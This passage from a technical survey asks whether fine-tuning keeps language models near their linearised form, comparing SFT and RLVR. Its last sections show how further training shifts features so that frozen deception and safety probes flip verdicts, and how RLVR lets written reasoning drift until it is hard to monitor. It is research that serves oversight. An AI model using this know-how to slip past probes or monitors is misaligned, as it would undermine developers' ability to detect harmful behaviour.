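Tomihari and Sato used the NTK to look for a further cause besides the better starting head. Training only the head with cross-entropy loss increases its norm, which rose from 0.78 to 31 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the lazy regime, feature movement grows with the head's norm and the resulting output change grows with the norm's square, so with a larger head, a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the output. But at a fixed learning rate and error, a larger head also moves the features more per step, so the benefit depends on training needing less total movement or using a smaller learning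 rate.

When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small language model, larger heads generally led to smaller feature changes, except on a dataset with 225 training examples. On RTE, training the head first reduced feature changes but raised the earlier layers' estimated share of the initial output change from 21% to 99%. The derivation treats fine-tuning as one pass over the data in the lazy regime, but the experiments ran for ten passes.

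The larger head makes the model overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 18.9% with head-first training and 13.6% without it. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data reduced the gaps to 2.4% and 1.8%. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed probability would need this correction.

Another option is to train both parts together but give the head a higher learning rate. In the two-coordinate example, making the head's learning rate ten times higher raises the final prediction from 0.786 to 0.957. On the animal images, however, Kumar and colleagues found that training the head first worked better than giving it a higher learning rate.

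Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a case where the frozen features are not enough to fit the true function, which is a sum of m + 1 simple nonlinear units. Pretraining has learned m of them exactly and left one spare unit in the network with tiny random weights. They let the head adapt infinitely faster than the hidden layer. Each hidden unit's direction turns at a rate inversely proportional to its squared size, so the spare unit learns the missing feature before the others have moved. The number of training examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m.

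Head-first training does not reach zero test error in this setting. Until the network learns the new feature, the best head compensates by distorting the weights on the existing features. Joint training therefore starts with errors that can push those features away from their pretrained values. Boursier and Flammarion's proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features and exactly one new feature, but it shows that a network can learn that feature without losing its old ones if its layers learn at suitable speeds.

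### Retraining the last layer afterwards

Features may contain the right information even when the head trained on them fails on unfamiliar inputs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on data with misleading patterns. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can label most images correctly from the background alone. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of images the classifier gets wrong most often, such as waterbirds on land.

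They fine-tuned a whole pretrained network on the biased data, discarded its head, and fitted a new linear head on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They did the same with two text datasets.

| Dataset | Misleading pattern | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
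| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

So training all the weights on biased data had left much of the relevant information linearly readable, but the old head had weighted it badly. This was often true even when the training data had no exceptions to the pattern. A bird classifier trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% once the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

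This doesn't contradict the distortion theorem, which concerns a head fitted only to the training distribution, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues refit the head on data that break the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, refitting the head on both coordinates after fine-tuning gives v = 0.868 and predictions of 1.104 and 0.868. The second prediction improves from 0.786, but one head weight can't correct two different errors. A real network has far more features, so a new head has more weights to adjust to compensate.

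Retraining the head has limits. It requires examples with group labels, so someone must already know what the misleading pattern is. When a very simple pattern predicted the label perfectly and the real feature was much harder to learn, the real feature could not be read accurately afterwards. Retraining the head raised the share of an image classifier's decisions based on shape rather than texture from 21% to only 34%, whereas training the whole network on images without texture raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to misleading patterns.

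### Results for language models

The image result does not carry over cleanly to text. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base on Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets:

| Method | Amazon (in distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| Head first, then full | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |
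| LoRA | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat the linear head on every shifted dataset, the opposite of the average result for images. Training the head first made the features move only about a tenth as far, but it changed out-of-distribution accuracy by at most 1.3 points in either direction, which is within the variation between runs. Keeping features close to their pretrained values therefore did not by itself make the model much more robust. One explanation is that RoBERTa's frozen features were not good enough for these tasks, so the theorem's main assumption failed. The linear head's poor in-distribution accuracy fits this explanation.

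More recent work on larger models found that frozen features can predict much about full fine-tuning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied relations such as the one between a place and its continent. They first measured how accurately a linear probe could read the continent from the model's representation of each place. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on pairs such as Paris and "crab", in which the animal name had been arbitrarily assigned to the place's continent. Without revealing this rule, they asked the model for the animal of a European place that was not in the training data.

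Within each of eleven models, the probe's accuracy across 70 relations correlated with success after fine-tuning at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the places or other subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, the continent corresponding to that animal was more often among the probe's top guesses than among the pretrained model's own.

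This is good evidence that pretrained linear structure shapes what full fine-tuning learns. But the new places came from the same relations as the training places, so the experiment didn't test a large distribution shift. It also shows that relations with accurate probes generalise better, which is weaker than a bound on the fine-tuned model's error.

The training objective also affects how much features change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses interpretability tools to compare the internal features of models after SFT and after reinforcement learning. SFT quickly introduced highly specialised features that settled early. Reinforcement learning changed the features more gradually and largely preserved the base model's representations. Disabling a small set of these features made the reinforcement-learned model worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved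 its performance on unseen tasks. The assumption of frozen features may therefore be closer to true for reinforcement learning than for SFT, although reinforcement learning still changes the features.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which weights it changes. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning all the model's parameters on one task left it worse at learning the opposite task from examples than fine-tuning only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. As in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the damage appeared on a task outside the fine-tuning data.

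### How pretraining sets the fine-tuning regime

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, attribute part of this variation to the weights left by pretraining. They analyse diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own first-layer weight and output weight, and its coefficient, β, is the product of the two. (The full model uses one such pair for positive contributions and one for negative.) After pretraining, they reset the output weights to a size γ and fine-tune all the weights.

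They prove that fine-tuning picks, among all the coefficients that fit the new data, those with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on coordinate i depends on

kᵢ = [ 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β̂ᵢ/c)²)) + γ² ]²,

where β̂ᵢ is the coefficient learned in pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and λ runs from −1, when the output layer dominates, to 1, when the first layer does.

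If √kᵢ is large compared with the new coefficient βᵢ, the penalty is about βᵢ²/(2√kᵢ), as in a linear model with fixed features. If √kᵢ is small, the model is in the feature-learning regime, where the penalty is roughly proportional to |βᵢ| and favours using only a few coordinates. A large pretrained coefficient β̂ᵢ increases kᵢ, which lowers the penalty for using that coordinate again.

Different starting weights therefore lead to different kinds of fine-tuning. When c or γ is very large, fine-tuning is lazy and does not depend on what was learned in pretraining. With a small c and a dominant first layer, it is still lazy but reuses the pretrained features. With a small γ and a dominant output layer, it learns features but makes little use of the pretrained ones. Between these cases, it can both reuse pretrained features and select among them, which works best when the new task needs only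 some of them. According to the theory, reuse and selection cannot both be at their strongest at the same time.

In this model, the balance λ affects fine-tuning but not which function pretraining learns, so two pretrained networks can give identical outputs and still fine-tune in different regimes. The same is true in the two-coordinate example, where features of 10 with a head of 0.1 compute the same function as features of 1 with a head of 1. Testing a pretrained model's outputs is therefore not enough to show that a theorem about lazy fine-tuning applies to it.

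Anguita and colleagues tested their theory on an image network, pretraining it on 98 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuning it on the other two, over fifty random splits. As the theory predicts, starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and starting with larger weights overall reduced it, although the ordering of the individual scales was not always consistent. Fine-tuning also compressed the final features while keeping them aligned with the pretrained ones, which is the predicted sign of reuse combined with feature learning. Their formula for the error relies on the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, and they tested transformers only on modular addition. Language-model post-training also differs from their setup because it does not normally reset the output layer, so the theory alone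 can't place a large language model in one of these regimes.

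## How close real post-training stays to a linear model

Researchers can measure whether fine-tuning kept a particular language model in the lazy regime. Xue et al. and Dong et al. rely on the claim that it usually does, which goes back to experiments by Malladi et al. on one small model with few training examples. Newer measurements on larger models suggest that the claim holds fairly well for short RLVR runs but fails badly for large-scale SFT.

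### Few-shot classification with RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 text-classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class and five random samples of each dataset. They compared the results with regression on the empirical NTK, used as a stand-in for training the linearised model. The kernel solved 12 tasks by their criterion, which required at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracies on five of the 14 tasks for training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

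| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 62.1% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| SNLI (entailment, contradiction or neither) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
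| TREC (type of question) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel's success on a task shows that the gradient features are good enough for it, but fine-tuning may still have worked in another way. Malladi and colleagues therefore tested the two conditions for lazy training directly. For the linearisation test, they put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model and measured its accuracy. A run passes if the linearised model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. For the fixed-features test, they computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning. A run passes if the kernel's entries change by less than 2.0 times their original size on average. Only 8 of the 12 tasks passed both tests consistently.

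They chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are lenient. On RTE with 16 examples per class, the kernel needed only 54% accuracy to count as solving the task, where random guessing gets about 50%. The kernel can also pass the fixed-features test even if its entries almost triple on average.

The earlier run of the product model f = u·v, with a start of 1 and a target of 2, passes both tests but isn't lazy in any sense that a proof could use. The model's kernel changes by exactly 2κ relative to its starting value, so it passes the kernel test whenever κ is below 1, whereas the laziness criterion requires κ to be far below 1. In this run, κ was 0.5 and each weight grew by 41%. With the trained weights, the linearised model outputs 1 + 2 × 0.414 = 1.83, which is 83% of the improvement from 1 to 2.

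The kernel test also excluded few tasks. With SGD and 64 examples per class, SNLI and QNLI passed the kernel test but failed the linearisation test on all five samples.

More data often widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning. When the training data increased from 16 to 64 examples per class, the gap grew on five of the six sentence-pair tasks, for example from 7.9 to 11.8 points on SNLI, though it shrank on TREC. Developers often post-train on far more than a few hundred examples, and these results give little reason to think that the kernel would match fine-tuning at that scale.

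### Why the prompt matters

For the results above, Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank. After a film review, for example, they added "It was ___" and compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The task then resembles pretraining, and the model's existing output layer can serve as the classifier.

Their theorem formalises this idea. They call a task natural if, before fine-tuning starts, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero on every example as the pretrained network gets wider. An infinitely wide network would then have nothing left to learn. For natural tasks, and under technical conditions on the network, they prove that fine-tuning satisfies both kernel conditions in the limit of infinite width. The reasoning matches the formula for κ, in which starting closer to the target makes training lazier.

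A new, randomly initialised head can't satisfy this assumption, because its initial predictions are wrong however wide the model is. Malladi and colleagues trained the new head on frozen features before fine-tuning the rest, but the kernel was still up to 16 points less accurate than fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Reward models usually have a new head, so the evidence for lazy fine-tuning is weaker for them than for prompted classification.

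Poor prompts may explain some of the other failures, but the explanation is incomplete. The template for TREC added only a colon to the question, and the templates for SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, put "Maybe" between two sentences, which is often ungrammatical. However, the kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI even though RoBERTa was much better than chance on them before fine-tuning, and it often did well on QNLI and RTE, where RoBERTa had been close to chance. Malladi and colleagues don't explain this.

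The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning is lazy. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the kernel performed as well as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task lazily, but they selected a larger one when searching for the most accurate model. Developers also choose learning rates for performance, so their fine-tuning may leave the lazy regime even when the task doesn't require it to.

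### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

A developer could also try to make fine-tuning lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the squared loss, which pulls the weights w towards their pretrained values w₀.

Their theorem uses three quantities. R₀ is the size of the pretrained model's error on the training examples, L is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights, and M is the fastest rate at which the gradients can change. L and M need to hold only within some distance r of w₀. The penalty keeps the weights within 2LR₀/λ of w₀ however long training lasts, so a λ of at least 2LR₀/r keeps them inside that region. After training for a time t, which is the learning rate times the number of steps, the outputs of the fine-tuned network and the linearised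 model differ on the training inputs by at most

2L²R₀ · (4MR₀/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

As λ goes to zero, this bound becomes 4L²MR₀²t², which grows with the square of training time, like the bound of Chizat and colleagues. With a penalty, it eventually grows only in proportion to t, but it never levels off and soon exceeds 2R₀. Above that it is uninformative, because neither model's training error ever exceeds R₀, so their outputs can't differ by more than 2R₀. With a strong penalty, the bound passes 2R₀ at about t = 1/L². By then the linearised model has reduced its error by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, even in the direction it learns fastest.

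The "+1" in the formula causes this problem. The proof compares a penalised network with an unpenalised linearised model, so a stronger penalty restrains only the network. In the product model with a start of 1 and a target of 2, a penalty of λ = 10 stops the network at an output of 1.33. The linearised model stops at 1.29 with the same penalty but reaches 2 without it. If both models had the penalty, both would stay within 2LR₀/λ of w₀, and their outputs could differ by at most 4L²R₀/λ. That bound doesn't grow with time, but it is small only when the penalty also keeps both models close to their pretrained outputs.

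Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because they used cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam, and applied the penalty only where it would not increase the training loss. The CoLA task in the table is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Penalty λ | SST-2: distance from w₀ | SST-2: gap to linearised output | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: distance from w₀ | CoLA: gap to linearised output | CoLA: accuracy |
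|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |

A penalty of 10 kept the weights much closer to their starting point with almost no loss of accuracy. But on SST-2 it reduced the distance the weights moved by 87% and the gap to the linearised model by only 17%, and a weaker penalty of 0.5 left a larger gap than using no penalty. A penalty of 50 reduced the gap further but lowered accuracy on CoLA by 5 points. So the penalty limits how far the weights move more reliably than it makes the network linear.

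### Public reasoning models

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the linearisation gap on six much larger public models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Four were trained by RLVR and two by SFT. As in the linearisation test on RoBERTa, they put the trained weights into a linearised version of the starting model. They then compared the real and linearised models' next-token probabilities.

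Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a token to the other model's, over tokens drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two models are identical.

| Trained model | Starting model | Method | Training data | Divergence from linearised model | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
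| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT | Mixed | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | Maths | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | Code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | Maths and code | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | Maths | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | Qwen3-4B | RLVR | Maths | 0.052 | 79.3% |

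For the RLVR models, the linearised version typically gives the trained model's tokens a probability 4% to 12% too low. For the SFT models, the linearised version does worse than treating every token as equally likely. Its divergence is above 11.9, the maximum possible for a uniform guess over the Qwen vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

Small divergences per token can add up to a large one over a whole answer. At 0.05 per token, a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens has a total divergence of 50. A theorem about the probability of complete answers would therefore need a much tighter match than one about single tokens.

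Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the internal representation changed. For each layer, they computed the average angle between the main directions along which the activations vary before training and those after. The angles were small after RLVR and much larger after SFT. This measurement is directly relevant to theorems that assume h(x) is fixed, since lazy training alone doesn't keep it fixed. But the measurement could miss changes in directions along which the activations vary little, and a linear probe may read one of those directions.

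Finally, they computed the NTK of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 inputs, using only the weights in its feed-forward layers. The relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning but were spread much more widely after SFT.

### Is it the training method?

The two groups of models differ in more than whether developers used SFT or RLVR. Only Qwen3-8B-Base appears in the table as the starting point for both methods. Its figures are 17.95 for SFT and 0.042 for RLVR, but only the SFT run used code, and the comparison does not control for the amount of training. In the 1.5-billion-weight family, RLVR started from the SFT model, which had already learned to reason at length, so RLVR had less left to change.

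The divergence also lacks a baseline. If training barely changes a model's outputs, almost any approximation around the starting point will look accurate, even one that ignores training. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what share of the improvement the linearised model recovered. Nguyen and colleagues report neither that share nor the divergence between each trained model and its starting model. The small values for RLVR show that the linearised model is close to the trained one, but not how much of RLVR's effect the linearised model captures.

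Nguyen and colleagues cite both the RoBERTa experiments and the work on the distance penalty as evidence that SFT is nearly lazy, although their own measurements show the opposite for two SFT models. The results are compatible because "SFT" covers very different kinds of training. A pretrained model has to change much less to choose between "great" and "terrible" after a few dozen examples than to write long solutions in another model's style. Applying a theorem about linear models to SFT therefore requires measuring how closely training follows a linear model for the model and data in question.

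Even if training were lazy, meaning the model stayed close to its linear approximation around the initial weights, some theorems about linear models would not apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR objective isn't convex even with frozen features, and the training data change as the model changes.

### Sparse updates

The last column of the table gives the share of weights that training left unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning updates only a small part of a language model, and Nguyen and colleagues offer lazy training as a possible explanation.

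However, update sparsity is a poor test of laziness, because the size and direction of the weight changes matter more than how many weights change. Klear-Reasoner, an SFT model, had the largest divergence from its linearised version even though 69.5% of its weights were unchanged, a higher share than in two of the RLVR models. DeepCoder had a smaller divergence, 0.125, with only 45.5% of its weights unchanged.

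Sparse updates, like LoRA, can change the features, because changing one early weight can alter the inputs to every later layer. Rounding may also make the updates look sparser than they are. Developers often publish models in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so saving a model often erases changes of less than about 0.2% in a weight.

In a small experiment where they controlled the pretraining data, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a network on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it further with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The more uneven the pretraining data, the sparser the updates were and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. The starting NTK was also less aligned with the correct labels for those digits. So a sparse, lazy run can mean that the network is failing to learn a task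 its pretrained features don't support. Such a run may suit a guarantee that needs stable features, but only if the developer doesn't need the model to learn that task.

### Alignment drift during training

The public models came from different developers with different training recipes. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, using both full SFT and RLVR, then tested behaviour unrelated to the training task, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction.

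On average, SFT moved these scores by 4.96 percentage points in either direction, and RLVR moved them by 1.53. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted by a statistically clear margin after SFT and 3 after RLVR. About half of the changes after SFT were improvements, as were two of the three clear shifts after RLVR. The third was a large change in how often Llama 3.1 8B made up facts.

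The drift from SFT grew during training. For example, one model trained on mathematics had lost 7.4 points on a test of following formatting instructions by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. Sycophancy sometimes shifted and then partly recovered, but the internal representation kept moving away from its starting point. A behavioural score that returns to normal is therefore no evidence that the features have returned too. RLVR models mostly stayed near the baseline throughout.

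Elcock and colleagues also studied how the models represent seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking. For each, they computed the average activation for examples with and without the behaviour and measured the distance between the two averages. SFT shrank this distance for several concepts, while RLVR largely preserved it. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. But two averages can stay equally far apart while the direction between them rotates, so a stable distance doesn't mean an old probe still works.

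The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either. SFT's peak learning rate was four times RLVR's on mathematics and twice RLVR's on programming, and SFT ran for about twice as many steps. Even allowing for SFT's decaying schedule, its learning rate summed over all steps was roughly five times RLVR's on mathematics and twice RLVR's on programming. With optimisers like Adam, that sum roughly limits how far each weight can move, so the difference in learning rates and steps could explain much of the difference in drift. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run.

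RLVR also had a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities, while ordinary SFT had none. Elcock and colleagues tested the effect of such a penalty by adding it to SFT on two of the models, keeping the learning rate and number of steps unchanged. Average drift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one. The theorem about the distance penalty doesn't cover this penalty because it acts on outputs, not weights. The penalty also undid some of SFT's improvements.

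### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

RLVR can leave the lazy regime as well. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the harder problems in a competition mathematics dataset and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. The linearised approximation began to break down, and the model gradually lost the ability to solve easier problems. At the same time, it became steadily more likely to solve, at least once in 128 attempts, problems that the starting model had never solved.

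Developers who use RLVR to push a model past what it can already do are probably in this situation. The four public RLVR models, which have at most 8 billion weights, can't show how far larger models move during longer training.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion by studying how a model's written reasoning drifts from ordinary human language, which can make it hard to monitor. They define this drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model's text, and prove that it is bounded under SFT but not under RLVR.

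In the RLVR proof, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning before it can become arbitrarily strange without lowering the reward. In SFT, the training data include the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller assume that every possible text has nonzero probability in the SFT data and that the loss never rises above its starting value. The model then can't drive any text's probability to zero, which limits the drift.

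The theorems describe what each objective allows rather than what an optimiser does, so they are compatible with the finding that RLVR changes models less than SFT. They treat training as any sequence of models whose reward never falls, or whose SFT loss never rises, with no learning rate and no limit on how far the weights move. A finite bound can also be very large. One simple bound is the starting loss multiplied by the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the SFT data. If some ordinary text is a million times rarer in the SFT data than in human language, this bound is at least a million times the starting loss.

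The theorems show that the RLVR objective doesn't keep the model near its starting point. When a model does stay close under RLVR, the likely reasons are small learning rates, short runs, KL penalties and tasks the model can already partly do, all of which a developer can change. In experiments, Sullivan and Koller found more language drift under RLVR than under SFT when the starting model lacked the behaviour the task required. That fits the breakdown of linearity on hard mathematics problems.

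### Reinforcement learning from a learned reward

Much of the theory of preference learning concerns RLHF, where the reward is learned, so the RLVR results may not apply there. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studied training with a learned reward, using the public reward model ArmoRM to train Pythia 2.8B on general instructions. But the analysis covers one small step at a time, and the kernel may change between steps. The paper doesn't measure how far training departs from a linearised model or how much the kernel changes over the whole run.

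Tomihari splits the NTK into a part from the head and a part from the earlier layers, as Tomihari and Sato did for SFT. Suppose that the model writes token y after some text and earns a positive reward. The head's part of the update then changes the score of every token, in some other context, in proportion to

(h·h′) · (e_y − p).

Here h and h′ are the feature vectors of the two contexts, p is the list of the model's token probabilities where it wrote y, and e_y is a list with 1 for y and 0 for every other token. In e_y − p, the entry for y is positive and the rest are negative, so if h·h′ is positive, the head's update raises y more than any other token, even in an unrelated context.

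Feature vectors in language models often point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means identical directions, and the lowest value in either model was positive. In a frozen-feature model of RLHF, rewarding an answer in one context would therefore also reinforce its tokens in other contexts, where they may be wrong. Training has to rely largely on the earlier layers to tell contexts apart.

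When Tomihari trained only the head by reinforcement learning, the reward barely improved. Training all the weights afterwards raised it substantially, and faster than standard training did. Training the head first did not reduce how much the features changed later, as it does in supervised fine-tuning. A linear head on frozen features was a poor substitute for full training in this experiment, although the full run might still have been lazy, meaning that the model stayed close to linear in the gradient features ∇f.

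We also have reason to expect a learned reward to move a model further than a verifiable one. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for most of the RLVR models above, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If a checker marks every answer right or every answer wrong, all the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns even tiny differences into updates of normal size, so training has no natural stopping point. None of the studies above tested this or measured the linearisation gap for a model trained on a learned reward, so the evidence that RLVR is nearly linear can't yet support a theorem about RLHF.

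## A monitoring probe on a model that is trained further

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe to flag deception or harmful requests, then trains the model further for a purpose unrelated to the probe. The probe computes a score, w·h(x) + b, from the model's features h(x) and flags the input if the score is positive. After the further training, the probe applies the same w and b to new features, h′(x), so its accuracy depends on how the features have changed.

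### What the theorem guarantees

The classical guarantee uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d features it is d + 1. In the form that *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives, the classifier with the fewest errors on n labelled examples has an expected error on new inputs of at most

16 √( [(d + 1) log n + 4] / 2n )

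above that of the best linear classifier. With 4,096 features and a million examples, this comes to 2.7, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a bound that depends on the size of the features and not on their number. If the features lie in a ball of radius ρ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every probe with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ (and scores measured from the ball's centre) satisfies

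true error ≤ margin loss + 2Λρ/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n).

The margin loss is the average penalty on the training examples. A wrong verdict gets a penalty of 1, and a correct one gets some penalty if its score is within 1 of the boundary. For features of norm 10 and a unit-norm probe with a desired margin of 0.5, rescaling the margin to 1 gives Λ = 2 and ρ = 10. At δ = 5%, the two extra terms add 0.70 with 4,000 examples and 0.11 with 160,000. Hai and Li also prove that in the worst case no learning rule can bring the excess error below a constant times √(d/n), where d is now the number of dimensions in which the features vary. Halving that error therefore takes four times as many labels.

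Both bounds compare the probe's average loss on a sample with its average loss on the population, and both averages must use the same feature map and data distribution. Further training replaces h with h′ for new inputs only, so the comparison no longer holds. The bound for a head also fails if the head and the layers below it train together. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) points out that the millions of LoRA weights then dominate the VC dimension.

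### The margin condition

A simple condition can still protect individual verdicts. If w has norm 1, the score is the signed distance from the probe's boundary, and its absolute value is the margin. Further training changes the score by w·(h′ − h), which can't exceed the distance ‖h′ − h‖. The verdict therefore stays the same if

‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ < |w·h(x) + b|.

If further training rotates a feature vector of norm 10 by an angle φ, the vector moves by 20 sin(φ/2). With a margin of 0.5, the probe's verdict cannot flip while the rotation stays below about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees. A rotation of 0.02 radians moves the vector by about 0.2, which is within the margin. A rotation of 0.1 radians moves it by about 1.0, so the verdict may flip.

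*STABLE* (2026) proves a similar result for movement of the weights. If each class score changes by at most C per unit of weight movement, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2C times the distance the weights move. For a probe with one score, the factor is C. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting point could therefore preserve every verdict that has a large enough margin, but only if C is a true upper bound. *STABLE* estimates C from observed score changes, so its estimate could be too low.

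The margin condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because only movement along w changes the score. A random movement of length 1.0 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/64 along w, so it would change the score by only about 0.016.

Fine-tuning doesn't move features at random, though. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on each of several datasets and measured how far the average benign prompt moved at layer 12, in standardised features. It moved 29 units on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with about 0.04 of that along the probe's direction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it moved 51 units, with about 2.1 along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the probe's false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after Alpaca and 21 times after PKU-SafeRLHF.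 Training on safety data did the most damage to the safety probe, even though a developer may see such data as the least worrying kind.

### Why average drift is not enough

Researchers usually report how far features moved on average, but the margin condition applies to each input separately. Suppose every input has a margin of 0.5 and the average movement is 0.2. If every vector moved by 0.2, all the verdicts are safe, but if 90% of the vectors stayed still and 10% moved by 2.0, a tenth of the verdicts may flip. The average guarantees only that at most 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the inputs moved as far as the margin. It doesn't show which ones, and the inputs that matter most to a monitor may be rare. If one input in a thousand is deceptive and all of those move by 2.0, they add only 0.002 to the average.

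Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between representations, equals 1 when two representations are identical, but also when one is a rotated or shifted copy of the other. Either change can ruin a frozen probe. Shire and Kim measured a CKA of at least 0.993 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer they tested, yet a frozen probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

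### Frozen probes on later checkpoints

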